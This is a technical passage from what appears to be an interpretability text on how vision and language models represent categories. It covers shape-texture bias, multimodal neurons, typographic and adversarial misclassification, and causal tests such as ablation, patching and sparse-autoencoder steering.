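A hidden layer can also have a peak because of how the input is written or divided up. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested six language models on sentences containing numbers from 4 to 20. He compared two descriptions of the distances between activations. In the first, the distance depended only on how much the numbers differed on a logarithmic scale. The second added a fixed amount when one number had a single digit and the other had two. In all six models, the second description fitted better in every middle layer he chose for the main test, but not in the early or late layers. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average of the other steps. There was no such jump around 15, where the number of digits doesn't change.

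Only two of the six models reliably classified numbers as having one digit or two. In the other four, the boundary appears in the hidden layers but not in the answers, which is the reverse of the graded unit with the steep readout. The models also showed no boundary at about 22 degrees, between cold and hot temperatures, even though language has words for both. Cacioli concludes that a break in the input format is enough to produce the pattern, and that knowing the categories is not enough.

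The result at 100 is the most convincing, because the advantage of the second description was 4 to 13 times as large there as at 10. At 10, the advantage was small, and in the weakest model it was about as large as at 150, a control position with no boundary. The effect of the format is also hard to separate from learning, because all six models were trained on huge amounts of text in which people use one-digit and two-digit numbers differently. Further training to follow instructions isn't the cause of the boundary, since the one model without that training had the same boundary.

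Vision transformers have a similar break in their input because they cut images into patches. If a dog slides slowly across the picture, its nose enters a new patch every 16 pixels, and a unit's activation might jump there for reasons unrelated to categories. To check this, a researcher can repeat the series with every image shifted by 8 pixels. A jump caused by the patches will then occur at a different point in the series, while a jump caused by the category should stay at the same image.

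### Regions around typical examples

We have so far treated categories as having boundaries. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors describes concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, size and weight. Each region is convex, which means that if two points belong to it, so does every point on the straight line between them. The region also has a typical example, and things belong to the concept more strongly the closer they are to that example. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are inside the region for birds.

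Fel and colleagues propose that vision transformers such as DINOv2 organise their activations in a similar way. They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after a way of adding shapes. The Minkowski sum of two shapes is the set of all points that result from adding a point in one to a point in the other. On this hypothesis, the activation vector of a token is

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with every zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each i.

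The index i runs over a few active groups, such as animals, colours and textures. The vectors aᵢⱼ are the archetypes, or extreme examples, in group i, and the weights zᵢⱼ measure how much of each archetype the token contains. A token on a brown rabbit might be 0.9 rabbit and 0.1 fox in the animal group, plus 0.8 brown and 0.2 white in the colour group.

In this arrangement, the same activations can give both an image's class and its degree of resemblance to each archetype. Suppose the animal group has only the archetypes "dog" and "cat", and a series of images moves the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten equal steps. The activations change by the same amount at each step, so the neighbour test finds no peak. But if each image belongs to the class of its nearest archetype, its class changes from dog to cat at the halfway point. Whether that class matters depends on whether the response of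 a later part of the network changes sharply there.

The hypothesis fits the way transformers work. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so it lies in the convex region spanned by those vectors. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of their regions. This argument is mathematically sound, but it also applies to a transformer with random weights. It shows that attention can produce such shapes, but it doesn't establish that their corners represent concepts such as rabbits or the colour brown.

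Fel and colleagues offer three observations from DINOv2, which they describe as preliminary evidence and not proof:

- When they moved in a straight line from one token's activations to another's, they soon left the area where real activations lie. Paths made of short hops between neighbouring tokens stayed close to it.
- They could reconstruct an image's tokens as mixtures of about ten archetypes, at least as accurately as a sparse autoencoder did.
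- The archetypes fell into groups that tended to be active together.

The straight lines are awkward for the hypothesis because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two of its points should never leave it. The observation fits the hypothesis only if the two tokens use different groups of archetypes, or if real images fill only part of the region. The comparison with the autoencoder is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten archetypes are specific to one image, while an autoencoder's dictionary has to work for all images. The grouping is compatible with the hypothesis, but the small subspaces of a block-sparse featurizer could produce something similar.

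A linear readout can't test whether a network represents a class as a convex region, because the readout's flat boundaries give every class a convex region in any network. If the readout classifies the activations of two photographs as "dog", it will always classify their average as "dog" too. A more informative test would be to find real photographs whose activations lie between those of two dog photographs, and check whether people say these photographs show dogs.

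The hypothesis makes one prediction that separates it from the idea that a concept is a direction. If "dog" is an archetype, pushing activations toward it should have the strongest effect at the archetype and a weaker effect beyond it, as the activations leave the region where real images lie. If "dog" were a direction, pushing further along it should keep making the activations more doglike.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, one layer's activations don't determine which groups produced them. In one dimension, the segment from 0 to 3 is the Minkowski sum of the segments from 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, but also of two segments from 0 to 1.5. More complicated shapes have the same problem, so two researchers could divide the same activations into different sets of concepts and both reconstruct them perfectly. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers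 to choose between such divisions, since these show how the network formed the sum.

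## Testing whether a feature follows the object or its appearance

A series of images that turns a dog into a cat changes the animal's shape, coat and identity together. Even if the robot's unit switches off abruptly halfway through, it could be responding to any of the three. To separate them, a researcher changes how the object looks without changing what it is, and then swaps in a different object with the same appearance. The table shows what four descriptions of the unit predict in each case.

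| Image | Dogs | Fur | Outline of a standing dog | Anything associated with dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink drawing of a standing dog | high | low | high | high |
| Dog curled up asleep | high | high | low | high |
| Teapot covered in brown fur | low | high | low | low |
| Mug with the word "dog" on it | low | low | low | high |

The researcher has to decide beforehand whether a drawing of a dog counts as a dog. In the first column, it does. No single image separates all four descriptions, but each predicts a different pattern across the four images.

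### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The best-known test of this kind measures whether viewers classify an object by its shape or its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues took 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures from 16 everyday categories. They used a separate neural network to apply the textures to the objects, producing 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 icons. The score was the number of answers that matched the shape, divided by the number that matched either the shape or the texture.

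People chose the shape 95.9% of the time, InceptionV1 31.2% and ResNet-50 22.1%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped. The new network chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to make it do so.

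Later researchers found several faults in the test. The repainting covered the background as well as the object, and *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture grew steadily as more of the background became visible. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased people towards shape. The score also doesn't show how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When ordinary convolutional networks could give any of their usual answers, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither.

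In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of making two compete. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

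| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when small parts of the image were shuffled than when textures were smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape. The comparison is imperfect because smoothing leaves some texture and shuffling adds edges that real photographs don't have. But it shows that a network can classify objects by texture when texture and shape conflict, and still recognise most objects when much of the texture is removed.

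### Shape and texture in current encoders

Two cleaner tests suggest that the 2018 result no longer describes the encoders in common use. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made separate images of pure shape, from classes such as clocks, and pure texture, from classes such as strawberries. They measured how high each network ranked the right class among all its answers. ResNet-50 used the two cues about equally, while DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, favoured shape. The test shows which cue a network can use, but it can't show which one the network follows when they disagree, because no image contains both.

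*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) kept the local appearance exactly the same and changed the object. It used generated sets of 16 square patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network is marked correct only if it recognises both pictures, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

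A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%. A transformer of the same size from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, scored 77.8%, although the two were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. A DINOv2 model scored 61.1% and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Training on repainted photographs made little difference to this score, although it had greatly raised the older shape score.

Doshi and colleagues also applied the test inside the networks. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another relative of CLIP, two pictures made of the same patches had more similar activations than two different pictures of wolves. In the last layers, the two wolf pictures were more similar, and sharing patches no longer affected similarity. This change did not occur in ResNet-50. In DINOv2, the score fell sharply when each patch in the middle layers could exchange information only with nearby patches, but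 hardly changed when it could use only distant ones. So the network must combine information from across the image to recognise the arrangement.

DINOv2 learned this without labels or captions, so language isn't necessary, but it may help. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to ordinary training on labels shifted networks from texture towards shape.

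These results describe whole networks and layers. An encoder that recognises objects by their shape may still contain many units that respond to fur, and those units may be useful. The choice between cues also depends on how the rest of the system uses the encoder's activations. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) ran the original test on vision-language models, which answered by shape 53% to 74% of the time. Changing only the wording of the question could move that share as low as 49% and as high as 72%. The encoder must therefore have supplied both shape and texture, so a low shape score for the whole system wouldn't show that the robot's unit follows fur.

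### The Spider-Man neuron

A more extreme change of appearance is to replace a picture of a thing with its written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that still responds after this change. Neuron 244, near the end of a convolutional version of CLIP, responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the written word "spider". By comparison, a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not to drawings or text.

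Goh and colleagues looked for such neurons using optimised images, the photographs that activated each neuron most, and pictures of English words. They studied a few neurons more closely, including one that responds to Donald Trump. They sorted by hand about 650 images from across its range of activation. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. They also tested it on photographs of various people speaking at a microphone. It responded more weakly to Trump's colleagues, such as Mike Pence, than to Trump, and its response roughly followed how closely people associate each person with him.

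The Spider-Man neuron doesn't depend on one look, but a category feature for Spider-Man should also stay inactive for an ordinary spider, and one for Trump should treat Pence like any other person who isn't Trump. These neurons seem to measure association, which comes in degrees. Goh and colleagues warn that the term "concept neurons" could lead people to read too much into them, and compare the neurons to the topics that word embeddings capture. Some associations are superficial. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, apparently because their spellings are similar.

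The neurons lack a concept's category boundary, but a readout can use them with some of the flexibility that a concept requires. With an average of only three neurons per class, a linear readout put the right ImageNet class among its top five answers 56.4% of the time, although CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels.

The comparison with the human brain is less certain. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron in a patient's brain that responded to photographs and drawings of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, point out that CLIP has to map images to high-level meanings to succeed at its training task, but find it surprising that single neurons seem to represent some of these meanings. They add that the human finding is contested and that one of the scientists behind it now doubts it.

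### The apple marked "iPod"

If a written word activates the same units as the thing it names, a label can change the network's answer. CLIP correctly classified an apple as a Granny Smith, but with a handwritten "iPod" label stuck to the apple, it classified it as an iPod with near certainty. OpenAI describes a similar case involving a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Dollar signs written over a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

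OpenAI's explanation is that CLIP's features are very abstract. On this view, CLIP has something like a broad concept of an iPod that both the word and the device activate. A more modest explanation is that the units respond to whatever tends to appear with captions about iPods, including the word, without representing the device itself. CLIP's training rewards that kind of association.

The wording of the question may also have caused the wrong answer, and I think this is the best explanation. The photograph shows an apple and the word "iPod", but CLIP had to choose a single class name and had no instruction to ignore writing. Somebody posting this photograph online might well mention the iPod label. More specific captions greatly reduced such mistakes, which suggests that the image's vector still contained information about the apple. This doesn't show what the units represent, though,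 because a unit that responds equally to the device and the word doesn't by itself give a later layer enough information to distinguish them.

For a fairer test, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 scenes of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and made copies with the writing covered up. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note.

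| Model | Correct with a blank note | Correct with a misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, large | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Versions of CLIP with the same architecture ranged from 68% to 92%, depending on which image collection they were trained on. LLaVA, a vision-language model, uses the encoder in the first row. Its language model can't name an object that the encoder has discarded, so LLaVA's result means the activations must still have distinguished the object from the word. However, the two systems don't use exactly the same activations. CLIP compares one summary vector with each caption, whereas LLaVA's language model receives the tokens for all the patches.

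Reading and object recognition also appear to be partly separate inside CLIP. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified attention heads that carry information about written text. Suppressing these heads raised accuracy on images containing misleading text by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on general image recognition by no more than 1%.

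Current vision-language models still differ widely in how often they follow a pictured object rather than a word written over it. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, laid the name of one object over a picture of another and asked which option best described the image. Gemma-4-12B chose the pictured object 93.4% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 56.7%. Different sizes of Qwen3.5 ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. People chose the object only 67.5% of the time, which supports the suspicion that the question has no single right answer. Gemma-4-12B named the object in 99.0% of its answers when told to use the object, and the word in 98.7% when told to use the word.

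The written word "dog" is therefore a useful test image for the robot's unit. If the unit responds to it, the researcher should also check whether other units respond differently to the word and the animal, and whether the robot treats the two differently.

### Patterns that people do not see

A label is at least visible. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Small changes can have a large effect because a network adds up so many of them. If a unit multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results, then shifting every input by ε in the direction that raises the total changes it by

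ε Σ|wᵢ|.

If an image consists of 150,528 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights on those numbers have an average size of 0.01, then shifting each number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the weighted sum by about 15, although no pixel looks different.

One might conclude that such a network doesn't represent dogs or cats at all and has only learned meaningless quirks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this with small photographs from ten classes:

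1. Take a photograph of a dog and alter it slightly, until a trained network classifies it as a frog.
2. Label the altered photograph "frog", though it still looks like a dog to people. Treat every class in the same way, so that cats become "deer", for example.
3. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
4. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network classified about 44% of the ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. If it had learned from what people see, it would have called real dogs frogs and scored close to zero. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the false labels at random instead, accuracy was about 63%. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs and help to predict the class. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features.

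This doesn't explain every adversarial example. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered images that fool one network but from which a new network learns nothing useful about the real classes. So showing that a unit tracks a real pattern takes more than a successful attack; it needs a further test, such as training another network on the altered images.

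*Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (Buckner, 2020) considers what follows if the patterns are real. They could be properties of the world that people can't see, in which case networks might use them to make discoveries. They could also be artefacts of the way a network processes images. An artefact can still be informative. A lens flare in a photograph isn't an object in the scene, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner argues that researchers need to know how such patterns arise before deciding whether to trust or discard them.

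Whether the network has made a mistake depends on what its unit represents. Suppose an invisible change to a photograph of a teapot strongly activates the robot's unit. This is an error if the unit represents dogs, but if it represents a pattern that usually accompanies dogs, it has detected that pattern correctly. The same problem arises with the frog that snaps at a pellet.

Networks trained on adversarial examples can learn to resist these invisible changes. On the elephant-skin test, this training seemed to make networks rely more on shape. But Kim and colleagues found no significant change in preference with their cleaner images, and the training didn't make networks better at using either cue. Resistance to invisible changes is therefore poor evidence that a feature follows the object.

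### Which one is the odd one out?

The tests so far compare a network's answers with a researcher's idea of what the object is. Another approach is to compare which objects a network treats as similar with which objects people judge to be similar. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. The THINGS collection contains 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about 1,854 kinds of object.

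*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) determines a network's choice among three images by taking the dot product of the activations for each pair. The pair with the highest dot product belongs together, and the third image is the odd one out. Suppose a network represents only redness and being food, so that a fire engine is (1, 0), a strawberry (1, 1) and a banana (0, 1). The strawberry's dot product with each of the others is 1, so the two pairs tie. The odd one out is the banana if redness has slightly more weight, and the fire engine if being food does.

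A matching choice doesn't show that people and the network used the same property. For a strawberry, a cherry and a blue car, both sets of weights lead to choosing the car. In *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a dog that is more similar to a cow than to a car. The reason could be that the dog and cow are both alive, or it could be their naturalness, size or shape. Their method breaks a table of similarities into a small number of non-negative dimensions, which researchers can inspect and name. In simulations, it recovered the true dimensions well unless they overlapped heavily.

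*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) uses a similar approach to compare people with networks. People's judgements depended mostly on semantic dimensions, which concern what kind of thing an object is, while the networks' dimensions were mainly visual. A direct comparison showed that many network dimensions that seemed to match human ones only approximated them and were less consistent. A network dimension that people would call "animal" may therefore include objects that only look like animals and leave out some real animals.

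Training affects this difference. In *Categories vs Semantic Features*, Suresh, Huang and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture on the same 330,000 images of 86 kinds of object. One learned to name the object's category, and the other to list its semantic features. The second network better predicted people's judgements about which objects are alike. So training a network to categorize images isn't the best way to get human-like similarities, even among objects in those categories.

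*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) compares current encoders with the THINGS judgements. The test is whether each object in a network's arrangement can be matched to the same object in people's arrangement using only the distances between objects, not their names. CLIP models matched both individual objects and broad groups well. Models trained without labels or captions did much worse, though their objects still formed clusters that resembled human categories. DINOv2's success with rearranged patches therefore doesn't imply that such a model groups objects by meaning as people do, because recognising a wolf from the arrangement of its parts still relies on how it looks.

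People's judgements also change with the situation, while an encoder normally gives an image the same activations every time. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) therefore uses a version of the task in which people judge similarity relative to a context image. It builds on older findings in psychology that distances between fixed points can predict human judgements well if the weight of each dimension varies with the context. So a network that seems to rely on appearance may already represent the semantic properties but give them too little weight. In the fire engine example, slightly more weight on being food is enough to change the answer.

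## Testing which tasks use a feature

Most of the tests so far change the image and measure how a unit responds. They can show that a unit tracks dogs, but not that the network uses that response, and probes often find information that a network never uses. To find out whether a task depends on a unit, a researcher has to change the unit's activation while the network runs and measure how the output changes.

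### Removing, setting and copying activations

Removing a unit, or ablation, means forcing its activation to zero. Setting it means fixing the activation at a chosen value, usually a high one. Copying, or activation patching, means recording the unit's activation for one image and inserting it while the network processes another. We can see the effect of each on the readout from the first section. Its three activations for a photograph of a dog were (2, 0.5, 1), and we change only the first.

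| Intervention | First activation | Score for "dog" | Score for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Remove the unit | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Set it to 4 | 4 | 6 | −2.5 |
| Copy it from a photograph of a car | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Removing the unit changes the answer to "car", so the original answer depended on it, given everything else the network was doing. Setting it to 4 doubles the score for "dog", which shows that the readout can respond to the unit, but perhaps no real photograph produces a 4. Copying the unit's value from one photograph to the other changes the answer, so the difference in this unit is enough to change it. None of the three tests shows which property the unit tracks, because the results would be the same if it tracked fur.

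### Early experiments on classifiers and generators

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They removed the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time, ranked them by how much their removal hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes, and then removed groups of units together.

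| Units removed | "Ski resort" or not (chance: 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers had chosen the units whose removal did the most damage, so some damage was inevitable. But they ranked the units on training photographs and measured the effect on new ones, and network dissection had independently matched the top four units to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

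The units that mattered to the most classes also matched their labels best, so a snow unit does more than help identify ski resorts. Another unit responded to airplanes, although no training label named them, and a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Both results suggest that units formed for one purpose can serve others.

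Bau and colleagues also removed units from an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. Units in a generator are active before the picture exists, so they help draw a tree rather than detect one. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees left 53.3% fewer tree pixels in 10,000 pictures of churches, and the generator filled the gaps with the walls and windows behind the trees. Setting 20 door units to high values on a building added doors that suited its size and style, but doing the same in the sky or on a tree added almost nothing.

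The earlier paper *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) measured the average causal effect of a set of units on an object, which is how much of the object appears when the units are forced on minus how much appears when they are forced off. Removing 20 units could erase most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms, but it only made tables and chairs smaller. The researchers suggest that the generator had learned to treat chairs as a necessary part of a conference room. A unit's effect therefore depends on its surroundings, so if forcing it on fails to insert an object in one place, the unit may still have a role in another.

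### Backups and counterweights

Removing a unit may change nothing because another unit can do the same work. For example, the generator sometimes drew large windows while its main window unit was inactive. The best evidence about such backups comes from language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup attention heads in the small language model GPT-2. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone scored 0.60 at identifying the backups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their contribution grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94. A researcher who removes units only one at a time could conclude that both the main unit and its backup are unimportant.

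*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers of several models, though it was partial and noisy. Some of it may not be repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that many of the units that seem to compensate already oppose the main unit before its removal. Suppose the main unit adds 5 to a score and another unit subtracts 0.4 for every 1 that the main unit adds. The score is 5 − 2 = 3, and removing the main unit takes it to 0. The score falls by only 3, although the main unit contributed 5, because the other unit stops subtracting 2. It hasn't taken over any of the main unit's work.

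Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions in four language models. The contributions of 68 reliably scaled in proportion to the main signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. They had selected directions linked to words for true and false, so the ratio may differ elsewhere, and nobody has shown that vision encoders contain as many opposing directions.

### Unnatural activations

Zero is not always a neutral value. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for a dog and 0.4 for a cat in the same pose. The midpoint is 0.7, so the cat is 0.3 below it and zero is 0.7 below it. Removing the unit by setting its activation to zero therefore moves it more than twice as far from the midpoint as a real cat would, in addition to deleting the difference between dogs and cats. Ahmad and colleagues put all such interventions on one scale, with the original input at +1, the midpoint at 0 and the contrasting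 input at −1. Zeroing this unit is a dose of −2.3 on that scale. Measuring the output at several doses between +1 and −1 is safer than using a single removal.

Copying uses a value that really occurred, but it can still create an unnatural combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose the activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the class average. Relative to that average, one image is at (1, 0) and another is at (0, 1). Copying the first image's first coordinate into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The paper also measures such departures in real models with three common methods, including one that uses sparse autoencoders.

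These departures are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they can mislead if they activate a pathway that is inactive for natural inputs. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, through a mechanism the network doesn't use in ordinary operation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a review, reports that researchers have shown that copying a subspace can succeed this way but disagree about how often it does. It also describes a partial remedy, which is to train a model of natural activations and use it to move altered activations back towards natural ones.

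### Random controls

Almost any large enough change to a network alters its output, so a researcher needs to compare the effect with that of a similar change to other units. In the 2018 generator study, Bau and colleagues removed 20 units that were active in pictures with visible flaws. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures 72.4% of the time, but they preferred only 49.9% of those made with random units removed. The improvement therefore depended on which units the researchers removed.

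Random directions can be too weak a control. In a layer with 768 activations, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given readout (the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.03), so pushing the activations along it will hardly change the answer. A stricter control uses other learned directions that are active about as often and as strongly as the one being tested.

### What each task draws from DINOv2

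Fel and colleagues ran the largest study of which features different visual tasks use, and proposed the Minkowski hypothesis from the same work. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of a DINOv2 model, using 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. This model turns each image into 261 tokens: 256 patch tokens, one class token and four register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. The autoencoder's dictionary has 32,000 units, about 8 of which are active for each token. They required each unit's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the dictionary more stable across training runs. The dictionary reproduces just over 88% of the variation in the activations.

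They then took linear readouts for three tasks: naming the object, dividing the image into labelled regions (segmentation) and estimating distance (depth). If d is a unit's direction, z its activation and w the readout's weights for one output, the unit's importance for that output is

importance = (average of z) × (d · w).

The output is a sum of terms z(d · w), one per unit, plus whatever the dictionary misses. Removing a unit takes away its term, so the score equals the average drop in the output after removal. The readout is the last step, so no later layer can compensate for the removal.

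The average can still give a misleading ranking. Suppose unit A has an activation of 0.2 for every token of every image and its d · w is 3, so its importance is 0.6. Unit B has an activation of 1 for one token in a hundred and 0 for the rest, and its d · w is 20, so its importance is 0.2. Unit A ranks higher, although it adds the same amount to every image and can't help tell them apart, while unit B could decide the answer whenever it is active. The dictionary does contain three units that are active across the whole collection and mark whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

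The tasks used largely different units. Classification used a broad and scattered set, while segmentation and depth used smaller sets whose directions were more alike than random ones. The classification set was probably broader partly because its readout had 1,000 outputs, which gave it more ways to use the dictionary. The depth results may be less complete than the others, because distance estimates seem to depend more on detail that an autoencoder can lose.

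**Segmentation.** All of the 50 most important units were active along the borders of objects, such as the edges of limbs, ears and towers.

**Depth.** Fel and colleagues altered photographs in five ways, such as blurring them, smoothing away shadows or warping their geometry, and measured how the 100 most important units responded. The units formed three families, which responded to different graded cues to distance. One family responded to perspective, such as lines that converge in the distance, another to shadows and gradual changes of light, and the third to changes between fine and coarse texture. Many units responded to a mixture of these cues.

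### Active everywhere except on the object

For classification, Fel and colleagues report that each ImageNet class tends to have two dominant units. One is active on the object, such as a rabbit. The other, which they call an "Elsewhere" unit, is active nearly everywhere else in the picture, but only if there is a rabbit in it.

To find out what causes an Elsewhere unit's response, researchers covered random parts of each picture 8,000 times and recorded the unit's activation. The rabbit mattered most, even though the unit was inactive there. When they hid the rabbit, the unit's activity in the background disappeared, so the unit isn't a detector of grass or typical rabbit surroundings.

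A classifier can use such a unit because the classifier's readout receives the average of the patch tokens, along with the class token. Suppose a rabbit covers 40 of the 256 patches. A rabbit unit with an activation of 2 on those patches contributes 40 × 2 / 256 = 0.31 to the average. An Elsewhere unit with an activation of only 0.5 on the other 216 patches contributes 0.42. The background patches can therefore contribute more evidence for "rabbit" than the rabbit patches do, and a unit can be evidence for a class even when the patches where it is active don't contain the object. Someone who looked only at where this unit is active would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

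Other encoders contain similar units. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, inspected 100 autoencoder units in each layer of a CLIP model. In layer 22, about 14% were active in places that didn't match the parts of the image causing the activity. One unit was most active on a patch of floor, but it depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image. To check their method, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added patches in order of estimated causal importance. This restored the units' activations much faster than adding the most active patches first.

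However, the "except on the object" part may come from the autoencoder. Suppose every token in the picture contains a component p for "there is a rabbit in this image", and tokens on the rabbit also contain a component h for "rabbit here". The autoencoder can represent the rabbit's tokens with one active unit instead of two by using one direction for p + h and another for p alone. The unit for p would then be inactive on the rabbit, even though the rabbit's tokens also contain p. To test this, a researcher could train a probe on background tokens to tell pictures with rabbits from pictures without them, and then apply it to tokens on the rabbit. If it works there too, DINOv2 has a general signal that a rabbit is present, which the autoencoder has split across two units.

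Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that standard sparse autoencoders often divide one concept in DINOv2 among several units and leave holes in the middle of objects. They trace part of the problem to the training objective, which treats neighbouring patches as unrelated, so shuffling all the patches of an image would not change the loss. An autoencoder whose objective rewards agreement between neighbours recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data.

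### Steering current encoders

Fel and colleagues altered images and analysed readouts, but they did not remove units from a running network. Newer experiments do change activations inside vision encoders. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed one autoencoder unit at a time in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and used a separate decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. If h is a token's original activation vector, the new one is

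h′ = h + (γ − 1)zd,

where γ = 0 removes the unit, γ = 1 changes nothing and larger values strengthen it. Adding only this difference keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the result. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar subtraction to strengthen all of an image's active units at once.

Judging from photographs alone, one unit could have represented pale tail feathers, a tail posture or a bird in flight. Strengthening the unit turned the tail bright white, which favoured the colour explanation. Gu and colleagues then had a language model predict which of two new photographs would activate a unit more. Adding the altered pictures to the usual examples of strong and weak activation raised accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, but only slightly, for example from 73.0% to 74.8% for DINOv3 on photographs of birds.

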